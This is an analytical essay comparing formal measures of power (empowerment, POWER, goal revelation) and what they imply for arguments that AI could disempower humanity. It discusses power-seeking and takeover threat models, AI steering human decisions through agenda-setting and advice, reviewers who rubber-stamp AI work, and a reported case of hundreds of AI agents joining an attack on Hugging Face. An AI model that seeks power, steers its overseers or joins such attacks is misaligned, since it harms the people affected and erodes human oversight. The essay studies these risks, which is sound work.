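Being able to predict something isn't enough to influence it. Prisoners can usually predict exactly when the guards will lock their cells, but they can't prevent it. A test of influence would have to ask people to predict how the system would respond to several different instructions, then check whether at least one of those responses is what they want.

Another suggestion is to ask people whether they feel disempowered. This is inexpensive and could reveal problems that don't appear in logs of computer activity. But the thumbs-up ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that people may not notice the problem, or may not mind it at the time. Asking them again months later, when they have seen the consequences, would probably be more informative.

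The most practical proposal is a test for rubber-stamping, which means approving an AI's decisions without properly checking them. The tester adds examples that a human reviewer should reject and counts how many the reviewer approves. Ordinary approval rates can't reveal rubber-stamping. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 pieces of work, 20 of which are faulty. A careful reviewer who catches 18 of the faults approves 98.2% of the work, and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. If the tester then adds 50 faulty pieces, the careful reviewer might catch 45 of them, while the other would catch none.

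A commenter points out that oversight can fail even when reviewers notice every fault. An organisation might respond too slowly, or ignore a warning for fear of liability. A fuller test would therefore follow each planted fault until somebody fixed it. Even then, the test would only show whether people can stop bad work, not whether they chose what work to do. In the agenda-setting example, people could reject any proposal, but the AI still steered them to its target outcome.

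### Estimates of control over resources

Some people have tried to estimate AI's future share of power directly. One of them used *reference classes*, sets of past cases that resemble a new one, to estimate how much of current human resources advanced AI might come to control. The results ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of roughly 16% to 26%. This person treated them as starting points and reached higher estimates after considering other evidence.

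The meaning of "control" matters more than the width of the range. In a later discussion, the same person interpreted the range as an estimate of how much of civilisation's future value would depend on what AI systems do. In this sense, AI systems could control resources even if people decided how those resources were used. For example, an AI that managed every pension fund exactly as savers asked would control a great deal.

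In the eight-outcome example, if the AI held the controls but always obeyed the humans, the entire future would depend on what the AI did, even though the humans chose the outcome. The 5% to 60% range is therefore not a forecast of lost human influence. The person who ran the exercise separately guessed, very roughly, that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future.

AI's share of GDP, an indicator that Kulveit and colleagues propose, is similarly ambiguous. One AI system might earn billions for an owner who decides how to spend all the money, while another earns less but chooses its own investments, suppliers and staff. The second would make more of the decisions despite having a smaller share of GDP, which is presumably why they also want to track unsupervised spending.

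### Two firms with the same indicator

The 80% figure in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) doesn't show how much control people have over the work. They could be deciding what to build, specifying how it should work and rejecting code that doesn't meet their standards. The same figure could also describe a firm where the AI suggests the next product, writes the code and explains why it is good, and people approve whatever it produces.

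Both firms would tell the Census Bureau that they use AI. If they used the same model, its time horizon would be the same, and AI would write 80% of the code in each. Even RAND's coalition metrics might not distinguish them, because people formally have the right of approval in both. Planted faults would probably reveal the difference quickly, as would a record of who proposed each project and how often people rejected one.

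At Anthropic, human review has become the main constraint on how fast the company can use new code. This is some evidence that reviewers read what they approve, since approving code without reading it takes very little time. But the delay also gives the company a reason to review less. If reviewers stopped reading the code, the delay would disappear and the figure would still be 80%.

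## Why the measures disagree

In the eight-outcome example, the AI can pick any of outcomes 1 to 4 and the humans can pick 7 or 8. The table lists their scores on the main measures. The scores hold if the controls always work, each side can pick its favourite outcome, and every outcome is a possible goal.

| Measure | The AI | The humans | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | 3 bits | 3 bits | Neither |
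| Empowerment | 2 bits | 1 bit | The AI |
| POWER | 4/5 | 2/3 | The AI |
| Human-power formula, applied to both | 2 bits | 1 bit | The AI |
| Largest deviation from the untouched world | 7/8 | 7/8 | Neither |
| Share of voting power | 100% | 100% | Neither |

Three measures produce ties because the AI's longer list of options makes no difference to them here. The other three scores rise with the number of options. Empowerment and the human-power formula give identical figures here only because the controls never fail and everything the agents can bring about counts as a goal.

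The measures disagree because they count different things. The disagreement can't come from missing data or difficult calculations, because we know everything about this example and the calculations take a few minutes.

No measure in the table puts the humans ahead, but small changes to the example would. The ranking can change because each side can do something the other can't. Oberman points out that measures which never fall when an agent gains options can contradict one another only about pairs where this is true.

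### Which outcomes to tell apart

Suppose outcomes 1 to 4 differ only in the colour of one wall, while a valley floods in outcome 7 but not in outcome 8. If nobody cares about the wall, it seems reasonable to merge 1 to 4 into a single outcome, which happens half the time when the AI doesn't intervene.

| Measure after merging outcomes 1 to 4 | The AI | The humans |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power, using default probabilities | 1 bit | 3 bits |
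| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Human-power formula | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Largest deviation from the untouched world | 1/2 | 7/8 |

The humans now lead on all five measures, although neither side has gained or lost an ability. The AI's empowerment drops to zero because it has only one outcome to choose from. Its optimisation power and deviation drop because the merged outcome was quite likely to happen anyway.

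Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that human goals are few and coarse compared with the environments people live in. For example, we care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies. A complete physical description would treat every arrangement of the dust as a separate outcome, so counting outcomes this way could give a vacuum cleaner more options than a parliament.

In practice, people merge outcomes when they think the difference between them doesn't matter. A rule that didn't depend on what anyone cares about would be useful. One such rule would merge two outcomes if nothing that happens later depends on the difference between them. But if small disturbances grow as they do in Lorenz's atmosphere, this rule would merge almost no outcomes over a long period, since even the colour of a wall changes how much sunlight it absorbs.

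This gives whoever draws up the list some control over the score. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that the level of detail in an AI system's model of the world, and the choice of possible goals, could lead to "wishful thinking". For example, an AI that had to show it was preserving people's power could offer them forty wall colours, list each as a separate goal, and leave the flood off the list.

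### Whose goals, and how much they matter

We could instead keep all eight outcomes and give more weight to the important ones. Suppose the flood would cause £10 million of damage. Only the wall's owner cares about its colour, and they would pay £50 to have their favourite instead of their least favourite. If we score each side by the difference between the best and worst outcomes on its list, the humans score £10 million and the AI scores £50. But if the owner lives uphill, where the flood wouldn't affect them, the AI has more power than the humans over what the owner cares about.

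Both calculations use the same facts but differ in whose losses they include, which is a value judgement. Treating all outcomes alike is also a value judgement, because it gives whether a wall is red or blue as much weight as whether there is a flood.

Two measures can also disagree when they use the same outcomes and the same goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain how by introducing a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is how many bits an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. For a person with several equally likely goals, no two of which can be satisfied at once, it links human power to empowerment:

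1. If the person usually attains whichever goal they pursue, an observer can usually work out the goal from the result. High human power therefore guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation.
2. The goal can affect the result only through the person's actions. The actions must therefore make at least as much difference to the result, in bits, as the result reveals about the goal.
3. Empowerment is the most difference the actions could make, so it can't be lower than goal revelation.

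Suppose 7 and 8 are the only goals, and the humans' controls slip one time in ten, giving one instead of the other. The humans then attain whichever goal they have 90% of the time. This success rate guarantees at least 0.53 bits of goal revelation, which is exactly their empowerment.

A high human-power score guarantees high empowerment, but the reverse isn't true. If someone secretly swaps the humans' buttons, the humans never get what they want, but goal revelation is still a full bit because an observer who knows about the swap can tell from the result which outcome they wanted. The board of useless switches gives a person 9 bits of empowerment but no goal revelation.

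In the random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated, the same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation only 57.8% of the time. Goal revelation and the minimum guaranteed by human power agreed on the best state 41.8% of the time. Choosing at random among 50 states would produce a match only 2% of the time, so the agreement is stronger than the researchers' comparison to a coin flip suggests. On average, the state with the most goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

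The measures agreed less in larger environments. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, but 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The real world is far larger than either environment, but these simulations are too simple to show how much lower the correlation would be there.

### How far ahead to look

An agent with many options now may have few later. A forest owner can choose among dozens of buyers this year, but after selling the forest they no longer have that choice.

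Suppose the AI's four outcomes are final, but each of the humans' two outcomes leads to a choice among eight new ones a year later. After the first step, the AI can reach four states and the humans two, so the AI is ahead by 2 bits to 1. After the second step, the AI can still reach only four, while the humans can reach 16, so the humans are ahead by 4 bits to 2.

POWER changes in the same direction. If all the rewards are independent and between 0 and 1, the AI's POWER is 4/5 at every discount factor. The humans' POWER is about 2/3 when the discount factor is close to 0, because only the next step matters then, and about 0.94 when it is close to 1.

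Turner and colleagues compare two states in a smaller example. An agent in the first state can stay there or visit one other state, from which it must come straight back. An agent in the second state can stay there or move to another state and remain in it. The second state's POWER is always 2/3. The first state's POWER is also close to 2/3 for an agent that cares about little beyond the next step, but it falls towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient, because the agent can spend at most half its time in the other state.

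A very long horizon hides temporary differences. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two positions in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two positions differs by at most 1 − γ. This limit is 0.1 when γ is 0.9, and 0.01 when γ is 0.99. Turner proves in his thesis that without discounting, POWER is the same in every state if an agent can get from any state to any other.

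By that standard, a country that lost all its influence but could win it back in two centuries would have lost no POWER. People living during those two centuries would probably disagree. Evidence can help us estimate how long a loss would last, but not decide how much weight to give the years before recovery.

### Why the scores aren't shares of a whole

In the first table, the AI has 2 bits of empowerment and the humans have 1. Each score is calculated as if the party being measured holds the controls, so the two can't be added to make 3 bits, the amount needed to choose freely among eight outcomes. Nor do they imply that the AI has two thirds of the power over the future.

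Suppose instead that the humans hold the controls, but the AI can override their choice with any of outcomes 1 to 4. We can measure each side's empowerment while holding the other's behaviour fixed:

- If the AI never overrides them, the humans have 1 bit.
- If it overrides them at random half the time, they have 0.5 bits.
- If it always overrides them, they have 0 bits.

The AI's abilities are the same in each case. If the humans are going to pick 7, the AI can let that stand or replace it with any of four other outcomes, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. When it never overrides the humans, they have 1 bit, and the two scores add up to 3.32 bits. But the AI and the humans together can reach only six outcomes, which is 2.58 bits. The humans can't guarantee either 7 or 8, because the AI is able to override their choice.

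The total can also be too low. Suppose two officers must both turn a key to open a safe. If each expects the other not to turn theirs, neither officer's choice makes any difference, so each has 0 bits of power. Together they have 1 bit, because they can open the safe or leave it shut.

Scores for a whole population have a related problem. *A Fair Objective* requires one person's score for two unrelated situations together to equal the sum of their scores for each, but notes in a footnote that this can't hold for several people at once. Suppose two people each have 1 bit in each situation. With the paper's formula and ξ = 1, their total is 0 for each situation. For both situations together, each person has 2 bits and the total is 1, although the separate totals add up to 0.

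Since the scores aren't shares, one side's score can fall without the other's rising. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If a faulty AI system jammed the controls, the random draw would again decide the outcome. The humans' score would fall from 1 bit to 0, but the AI couldn't choose the outcome either.

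*Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* describes games where everyone gets the same payoff, in which POWER isn't scarce in the sense that matters for conflict. The post suggests that scarcity might generally depend on how well the agents' goals align, but leaves open how to define this.

Some measures of power over others also depend on when we apply them. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures an agent's power over another by how much worse off the other would be if the agent acted to harm it for one step. Suppose all four of the AI's options flood the valley and differ only in the colour of the wall. Once the AI has the controls, every option is equally bad for the residents, so by this definition it has no power over them. One step earlier, the AI was going to leave the controls to the humans but could have taken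 them. Its power over the residents at that point was the difference, for them, between a dry valley and a flooded one.

### Who counts as one agent

Suppose four copies of one AI model replace the single AI. Copy 1 can produce only outcome 1, copy 2 only outcome 2, and so on. The copy that holds the controls has no choice, so it has 0 bits of empowerment. If the copies decide together which of them will take the controls, the group has 2 bits. If a lottery decides, all four outcomes are still possible, but nobody chooses among them, so the group has 0 bits.

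So we need to know whether something coordinates the copies, as well as whether they run the same software. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they call whatever sets the goals an *entity*. An entity can be a person, a machine, an organisation or a combination of these, and can contain smaller entities with goals of their own. By this definition, copies that set goals together could be one entity, even if each also had a separate task.

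Copies might also push events in the same direction without coordinating. For example, a thousand copies might advise a thousand firms and never communicate, but because of their shared training, each makes its firm slightly more likely to buy from the same supplier. Each copy has very little influence and none intends to help the supplier, but their combined effect could be large. The developer steered the market if it trained the copies to favour the supplier, whereas an accidental preference would change the market without anyone steering it.

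Chin and colleagues distinguish an entity from the *system* it uses to achieve its goals, though the two can overlap. If a delivery company tells an AI to shorten its routes and the AI redirects 10,000 vans, the company is the entity and the AI is part of its system. If the AI also proposed the target and the managers simply accepted it, the AI helped to set the goal. In both cases, adding the company's influence to the AI's would count the same vans twice.

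The boundary is no clearer when an AI only gives advice. Suppose the humans hold the controls and would choose 7 by themselves, but follow an AI's advice 65% of the time. If we treat them as separate agents, the AI can shift 65% of the probability to outcome 8, and the humans can guarantee only a 35% chance of 7. If we treat them as one agent, the pair can still choose between 7 and 8, as the humans could alone, so its empowerment is still 1 bit and doesn't reflect the change in who makes the choice.

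Counting agents does not remove the need to settle these boundaries. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and the research group Redwood found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, and that hundreds of them used a method one agent had designed.

The same difficulty applies to people. The first table's figure of 1 bit for the humans assumes that they can agree on 7 or 8. If they were still arguing when time ran out, the random draw would decide and they would have had no influence. Chin and colleagues list this failure to agree on a goal as one way a group can lose control. If all eight billion people acted together, they could presumably switch off any AI system that exists today, but treating humanity as a single agent assumes more coordination than it has ever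 had.

### Oberman's four conditions

One way to choose between measures is to write down what a good one must do. Oberman sets four conditions for measuring power when an AI gives a person advice:

1. It is *prior-free*, which means that it doesn't depend on a probability distribution over possible goals.
2. It measures steering and not luck, so it reflects the ability to make outcomes different and not how good the available outcomes already are.
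3. It is *calibrated*. It is exactly zero when the AI's messages have no effect, and equals the power of an agent acting directly when the person follows every message.
4. It can express a loss, as a single number for the gap between what the person could originally have attained and what they attain now.

He concludes that POWER fails the first two because it averages over a distribution of goals and gives a high score to an agent that receives large rewards whatever it does. Empowerment passes both but fails the fourth. If a person loses 1 bit of empowerment, we don't know whether they have lost something they wanted.

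These are fair descriptions of the two measures, but the conditions aren't neutral. The fourth excludes empowerment by requiring a measure to take account of goals, and the first excludes POWER by forbidding averaging over goals. The easiest way to satisfy both conditions is to assume that we know the person's goal. Oberman assumes this, and justifies the first condition by saying that the person has one utility function. *A Fair Objective* starts from the opposite assumption, that nobody can reliably identify people's goals.

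Whether a measure is prior-free can also depend on how we write it. The human-power formula contains no probabilities of goals, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that it is equivalent to treating every goal on the list as equally likely and calculating the probability of success. In the eight-outcome example, the humans can attain two of the eight goals, so the probability of success is 1/4 and the score is log₂ 8 + log₂ 1/4 = 3 − 2 = 1 bit, as before. If equal weights count as a prior, the formula fails Oberman's first condition.

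His own measures don't fully meet the second condition. A person who values every outcome at 1 can guarantee a value of 1 without being able to steer anything, which is much the same fault he finds in POWER. His final index avoids this by subtracting what the person has now from what they had before, so that constant good luck cancels out, but we could do the same with POWER. His measure of the AI's power has a similar fault, since it gives controls stuck on one outcome the same score as working ones.

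Oberman also needs two measures to meet all four conditions. His measure of the AI's power satisfies the third, and his measure of the person's power satisfies the fourth. This is reasonable because he wants to find out how much worse off an adviser could leave the person it advises, and he presents the conditions as requirements for that setting.

To compare the power of AI systems with that of humans, a measure should also score both in the same unit. Empowerment and POWER would meet this condition, but Oberman's pair would not. A list of conditions therefore helps show what a measure is for, but someone with a different question will write a different list.

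### Principle, computation and data

More evidence or faster computers would settle some disagreements about power, but not all of them. A useful test is whether two people who knew all the facts could still disagree.

| What someone has to decide | What evidence and computation could then show |
|---|---|
| Which differences between futures count | Which futures each agent could bring about |
| Whose goals count, and how much | How likely each agent is to attain those goals |
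| How far ahead to look | Which effects last that long |
| Whether to assume that others cooperate, resist or behave as predicted | How they would respond |
| What to treat as one agent | How closely its parts coordinate |

The obstacles in the left column are ones of principle, and all of them are present in the eight-outcome example, where nothing is uncertain. Those in the right column are practical, and some are severe. For example, *A Fair Objective* calculates human power exactly by working backwards from every possible final state, which the paper acknowledges is impossible when the model of the world is large. The paper describes plans to develop approximate methods.

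Practical obstacles can shrink. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how to estimate a minimum for goal revelation from two figures in an AI system's logs. One is *p*, how often users attain the goal they are pursuing. The other is *q*, how often a result would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. The minimum is:

p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose the list has ten equally likely goals, users attain their goal 80% of the time (*p*), and a typical result satisfies two of the ten, so *q* is 20%. The result must then contain at least 1.2 bits of information about the user's goal, out of a possible 3.32. If users did no better than chance, *p* would equal *q* and the minimum would be 0.

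This replaces a calculation over every possible future with two averages, but people still have to choose the list of goals and label which one each user was pursuing and whether they attained it. If the researchers had listed only one goal, "the user gets what they asked for", the minimum would be 0 bits whatever the logs contained, because there would be nothing to learn about which goal the user had.

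## Whether an argument for AI risk needs a number

Most arguments about catastrophic risk from AI use "power", "influence" and "control" in their everyday senses rather than any of these measures. That could be a serious weakness, because people may agree on the words while meaning different things. Or it may not matter, if the differences in power are large enough to be obvious without measurement.

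### Three arguments without a measure

One argument for concern about AI is designed to rest on few assumptions. It starts from the observation that every powerful system built so far, such as a court or a bank, has people as essential parts. If everyone at a court stayed home, nobody would serve a summons. Google's search engine can answer a query by itself but would soon fail without the people who maintain its software and data centres. A rover on Mars influences the future only through the people who use its data. AI systems could be the first to influence the future without relying on people at all.

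This is a reason to pay attention, though not yet a reason to worry. The argument continues:

1. People usually build and use whatever gives them power.
2. They can improve AI systems by trial and error at every level, which they have never been able to do with human minds.
3. Human power will therefore grow quickly, over years or decades, whether or not people later lose it to AI.
4. Threats to human survival have grown along with human power over the last few thousand years, so a rapid increase in power will probably bring more of them.

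A system counts as powerful if a small change to it would make a much larger difference to the future. This includes systems that affect the future without steering it, such as an unstable hillside above a town. Beyond this definition, the argument for AI risk requires only that human power has grown and will soon grow faster. It doesn't require assuming that AI systems have goals or comparing their power with that of humans.

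The argument seems weakest in its evidence that power brings danger. A critic objected that no technology threatened human survival before the 1940s, so history provides one or two examples at most. The reply was that earlier discoveries made the later threats possible. But by that reasoning, Michael Faraday's work on electricity raised the risk from AI, a claim that will persuade only people who already think AI is dangerous. A more exact definition of power wouldn't resolve this dispute.

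Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a more specific argument with six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use these systems.
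3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This grows until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity.
6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

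Carlsmith gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the six probabilities to get the probability that all the premises are true. Six premises at 60% each, for example, would give just under 5%. His own estimate was about 5% in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% a year later.

Power appears in four of Carlsmith's six premises, but the only amount he specifies is a trillion dollars, which measures damage, not power. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, which is close to empowerment, but doesn't count them. He also warns that such imprecise concepts might mislead readers. His fifth premise doesn't require one AI system to rule the world. He points out that no person or institution rules the world today, but chimpanzees are still disempowered relative to humans.

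Bales assumes that AI systems will gain a lot of power and examines whether humans would then lose power. Gaining "power to" do things doesn't by itself give anyone "power over" others, so someone who argues that humans would lose power has to explain what humans would lose and why AI systems would take it.

| What people lose | What it means | What would make it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over people | AI systems benefit from controlling people, and force works better than trade |
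| The capacity to live well | People can't get food and shelter or build meaningful lives | Some AI systems have goals so ambitious that they take the resources people need |
| A say in civilisation | Humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape society | Some AI systems have goals that depend on the long-term course of civilisation |

The first row depends on the AI system's capability falling in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weak system couldn't control people, while an extremely capable one might have no use for their labour and no reason to fear them. Force also has to be worth the risk. People would fight back with the AI systems they still controlled, and might find allies among AI systems they didn't control, so an AI system could do better by paying for what it wants.

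The second row doesn't depend on this zone, because an AI system could take resources that people need without wanting anything from those people. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than humans and pursue power without limit. But he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative and considers the matter unsettled. Whether the assumptions hold depends mostly on AI systems' goals and opportunities, which a score for their power wouldn't measure.

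### Claims that are true under any definition

A claim can include a vague word without harm if it stays true under every reasonable definition of that word. Tokyo is bigger than Monaco by area, population or income, so we don't have to choose a measure. Carlsmith makes a similar point about intelligence. Intelligence has many dimensions, but so does the quality of a house, and a mansion can still be better than a shack.

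Oberman's dominance order is an exact version of this idea. For every plan an agent could follow, he records how much time the world would spend in each state and what the agent would do there, with later times counting for less. Together, these records describe every future the agent could bring about. One position is at least as powerful as another if its set of futures includes every future in the other's set.

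This definition is equivalent to saying that the first position is at least as good as the second for every possible goal. If I can do everything you can, I can copy whatever you would do, so I never do worse. Conversely, if you can bring about a future that I can't, your position is better for the goal of bringing about that future.

A measure is *monotone* if it never falls when an agent gains options. Empowerment is monotone, and so is POWER for any distribution of goals. If one position dominates another, no monotone measure can rank the dominant one lower.

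In the eight-outcome example, neither side dominates, because the AI can't choose outcome 7 or 8 and the humans can't choose outcomes 1 to 4. Now suppose the AI can also choose 7 and 8. The table compares POWER before and after this change, using the same five distributions of goals as earlier.

| Rewards of the eight outcomes | The AI with 1 to 4 | The AI with 1 to 4, 7 and 8 | The humans with 7 and 8 |
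|---|---|---|---|
| Each is independent, between 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcomes 1 to 4 always have the same reward as one another | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Outcomes 1 to 4 are worth at most 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Before the change, the humans led in the last two rows. Afterwards they don't lead in any row, and no other distribution of goals could put them ahead. The AI's empowerment is now log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for the humans.

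The AI can still score lower than the humans on optimisation power, because each agent's score depends on its own preferences. If the AI likes 5 best, then 6, then 1, the best it can get is its third choice, which scores 1.4 bits. Humans who like 7 best score 3 bits, even though the AI can do everything they can.

Dominance also shows only which side has more power, not how much more. In the last row, the AI leads by only 0.69 to 0.67. If someone has copies of all your keys plus the key to a broom cupboard, they dominate you, but that extra key gives you no reason to fear them.

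Some useful results require only knowing which of two AIs has more influence. Oberman proves that when a person follows an AI's advice more often, the value they can guarantee never rises, whatever their goal. Suppose someone follows the advice 60% of the time. The AI could have the same effect on them as on someone who follows it 40% of the time, by using the extra 20% of the time to recommend what they were going to do anyway. An AI with more influence can therefore do everything that an AI with less influence can, so the worst it can do is at least as bad.

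The proof assumes that the AI can recommend anything the person might do. A navigation system that could recommend only the fastest route would be an exception. If drivers couldn't find that route by themselves, relying on the system more would guarantee them a quicker journey.

### Why real AI systems rarely dominate

Oberman's order compares different positions within one decision problem. It is hard to use it to compare AI systems with humans, because his records include what the agent does as well as what happens. If "the humans chose 7" and "the AI chose 7" are different futures, the AI can never dominate people, since it can't bring about a future that they chose for themselves. We can leave who chose out of the records, but then we are assuming that it doesn't matter.

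Even after that change, dominance is a demanding standard. An AI that could choose any outcome except 8 would have seven options to the humans' two but still wouldn't dominate them. In the real world, a group of AI systems might run the power stations, banks and armies but be unable to win a village election. People might be unable to stop these systems even though the systems wouldn't dominate them.

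The AI systems in Carlsmith's argument have to outperform people only at some tasks that bring power. He also notes that a single human without education or help would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Chimpanzees can do things that people can't, but that hasn't given them control over their future.

The lists of options also don't show who gets to use them. An AI that could choose only outcome 1 would still decide the whole future if it could stop humans from using their own options. So an AI can prevail without dominance, though dominance is enough to show that it has at least as much power as people.

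We can rank more cases by ignoring goals that nobody has. If the AI can choose everything except 8, and no one cares about the difference between 7 and 8, then it is at least as well placed for every goal that matters. This takes less information than POWER does, because we only have to say which goals are possible, not how likely each one is. But we again have to decide whose goals count, which was one of the main reasons the measures disagreed.

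The measures should mostly agree when one side's power is almost absolute, as it probably would be under Carlsmith's fifth premise, in which nearly everyone permanently loses power. But Bales argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment require the strongest assumptions about AI. So the claims that least need a measure are among the hardest to support. A more modest claim, such as that AI systems will have somewhat more influence than people by 2040, may be easier to support but could be true on one measure and false on another.

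### Prosperous and wretched futures

A critic of one argument for permanent human disempowerment by 2100 objected that "disempowerment" covers two different futures. In one, people receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living, and AI systems treat them well. In the other, people live in permanent poverty and oppression. The critic thinks the first future is acceptable and more or less what we should expect, and that the second is much less likely. An argument that establishes only "disempowerment" might therefore make readers fear the second future when it describes the first.

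A tiny share could be a large amount. If the world economy grew a thousandfold and the human share fell from nearly everything to 1%, people would have about ten times their present income. *Gradual Disempowerment* would call this relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment.

The philosopher who made the argument replied that he mainly meant oppression or extinction. He thought the ambiguity affected only the premise that disempowering people would be useful to AI systems with a wide range of goals. If AI systems preferred to compromise with people, the prosperous future would become much more likely than the wretched one.

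That led to a dispute about whether AI systems and people would compromise. The critic argued that war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, even when they have nothing in common. Someone else replied that the two sides might disagree about who would win. If AI systems put their chance of victory at 99% and people put their own at 50%, the sides would expect to win 149% of the world's resources between them. They could settle only if they also expected their combined losses from the war to equal at least 49% of those resources. An agreed measure of each side's strength might help them settle by bringing their expectations closer together.

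Carlsmith avoids much of the original objection by putting disempowerment in his fifth premise and catastrophe in his sixth. A looser definition of "disempowered" makes the fifth premise more likely and the sixth less likely. If it doubled the fifth premise's probability and halved the sixth's, his overall probability wouldn't change. He also doesn't assume that people should always keep their power. He is concerned with AI systems outside human control taking it from them.

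Bales likewise mostly leaves open whether a loss of power is bad. He imagines people running a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People would have no say in most of what happens, but he isn't sure we should call this disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate what the word means from whether the outcome is bad.

A measure of power wouldn't show how well people would live, because people with no influence would get the same score under a kind ruler as under a cruel one. It would be better to state separately how much power people would lose and how well they would live.

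### From intelligence to control

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions the assumption that AI systems more intelligent than people would take control from them. She argues that people owe their power mostly to the knowledge and institutions they share. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

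An AI system somewhat smarter than any person might add only a little to what society can already do. The power it gained would also depend on what people allowed it to do, such as own property, earn wages or hold office. If its owners kept the income from its work, the system might not grow richer.

Grace also finds little evidence that intelligence generally leads to control. Elephants are smarter than gnats, for example, but don't control them. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is a useful advantage but far too small to give them control of the world. AI systems would also be competing with people who have AI tools of their own. A system that acts independently might produce art much faster than someone in 2015, but not much faster than someone with the latest AI tools.

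She separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share of it later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain control even if they start with less. She knows of no good reason to believe either.

The second claim depends on rates of growth. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of the world's resources and people with 99%, and each side reinvests what it earns.

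| Yearly growth of AI systems' resources | Yearly growth of people's resources | When AI systems have half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Never |
| 10% | 5% | After about 99 years |
| 20% | 5% | After about 34 years |

To determine which row applies, we need to know not only that the AI systems are more intelligent, but also how much faster intelligence makes resources grow and whether the systems or their owners keep the proceeds.

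Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, so a large group of them might gain the advantages that a lone genius lacks. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that such a catastrophe will happen. She also calls "power" and "control" vague and doubts that control is zero-sum, though she guesses that more careful definitions wouldn't undermine the argument for risk.

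Carlsmith accepts several of these points. He writes that an AI system may outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best organisations, and that getting power is much harder than seeking it. A system's success would depend on the opposition it faced, which might include other AI systems and much better security than in 2021. He replies that a catastrophe doesn't require a lone genius, because many copies of an AI system could share information, coordinate more effectively than groups of people, and use automated factories, laboratories and weapons.

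Grace's last objection is that the same argument would make corporations an existential threat. They pursue goals that don't fully match human goals, they seek power, and they can do far more than any individual, but we don't usually expect them to end civilisation. She says that if corporations are safer because they consist of people, the argument about AI should include this difference. The argument about building blocks does include it, since it concerns systems that wouldn't need people. Carlsmith also notes that human abilities and values constrain ordinary corporations in ways that wouldn't apply to corporations without people.

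Even so, it is easy to go from a modest claim about influence to a much stronger one without noticing. Each of these claims requires more evidence than the one before:

1. AI systems influence the future.
2. They could do so without relying on people.
3. They have more influence than people.
4. They could get their way even if people resisted.
5. People could never regain control.

A recommendation algorithm is enough to establish the first claim. The argument about building blocks concerns the second, while Carlsmith's fifth premise requires something like the last two. All five claims could use the word "power", so a careless writer might present evidence for one as support for another. Writers would avoid most of this confusion by stating exactly which claim they mean, even without a way to measure power.

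### Trends and thresholds

We need numbers when the size or timing of a change matters, but we can sometimes tell its direction without them. If people lose some options and gain none, their power has not increased under any monotone measure. But new technology usually removes some options and adds others. If people can no longer find their way without a phone but can use it to talk to anyone in the world, whether they have gained power depends on how we weigh the two changes. We also need at least a rough scale to support the claim, made in the argument about building blocks, that power is growing quickly.

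Anyone who wants to trigger action at a certain level of AI influence has to specify that level. It can't be dominance, the point at which AI systems could do everything that people can, because by then it might be too late to stop them. The threshold therefore has to come earlier, when the measures of influence are more likely to disagree.

A regulator might want to suspend any AI system that has too much control over an electricity grid. Suppose one system manages 90% of the generating capacity, but engineers could take over from it in an hour. Another manages 20%, but replacing it would take a month. Which system has more control depends on whether the regulator measures capacity or the time needed to replace it.

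The regulator could act when either indicator passes its limit, or only when both do. Requiring every measure to agree makes sense for a claim that should hold under any definition, but it would delay an alarm until the slower indicator passed its limit. Acting on either one would give an earlier warning but cause more false alarms, so the choice depends on how much harm a needless suspension would do.

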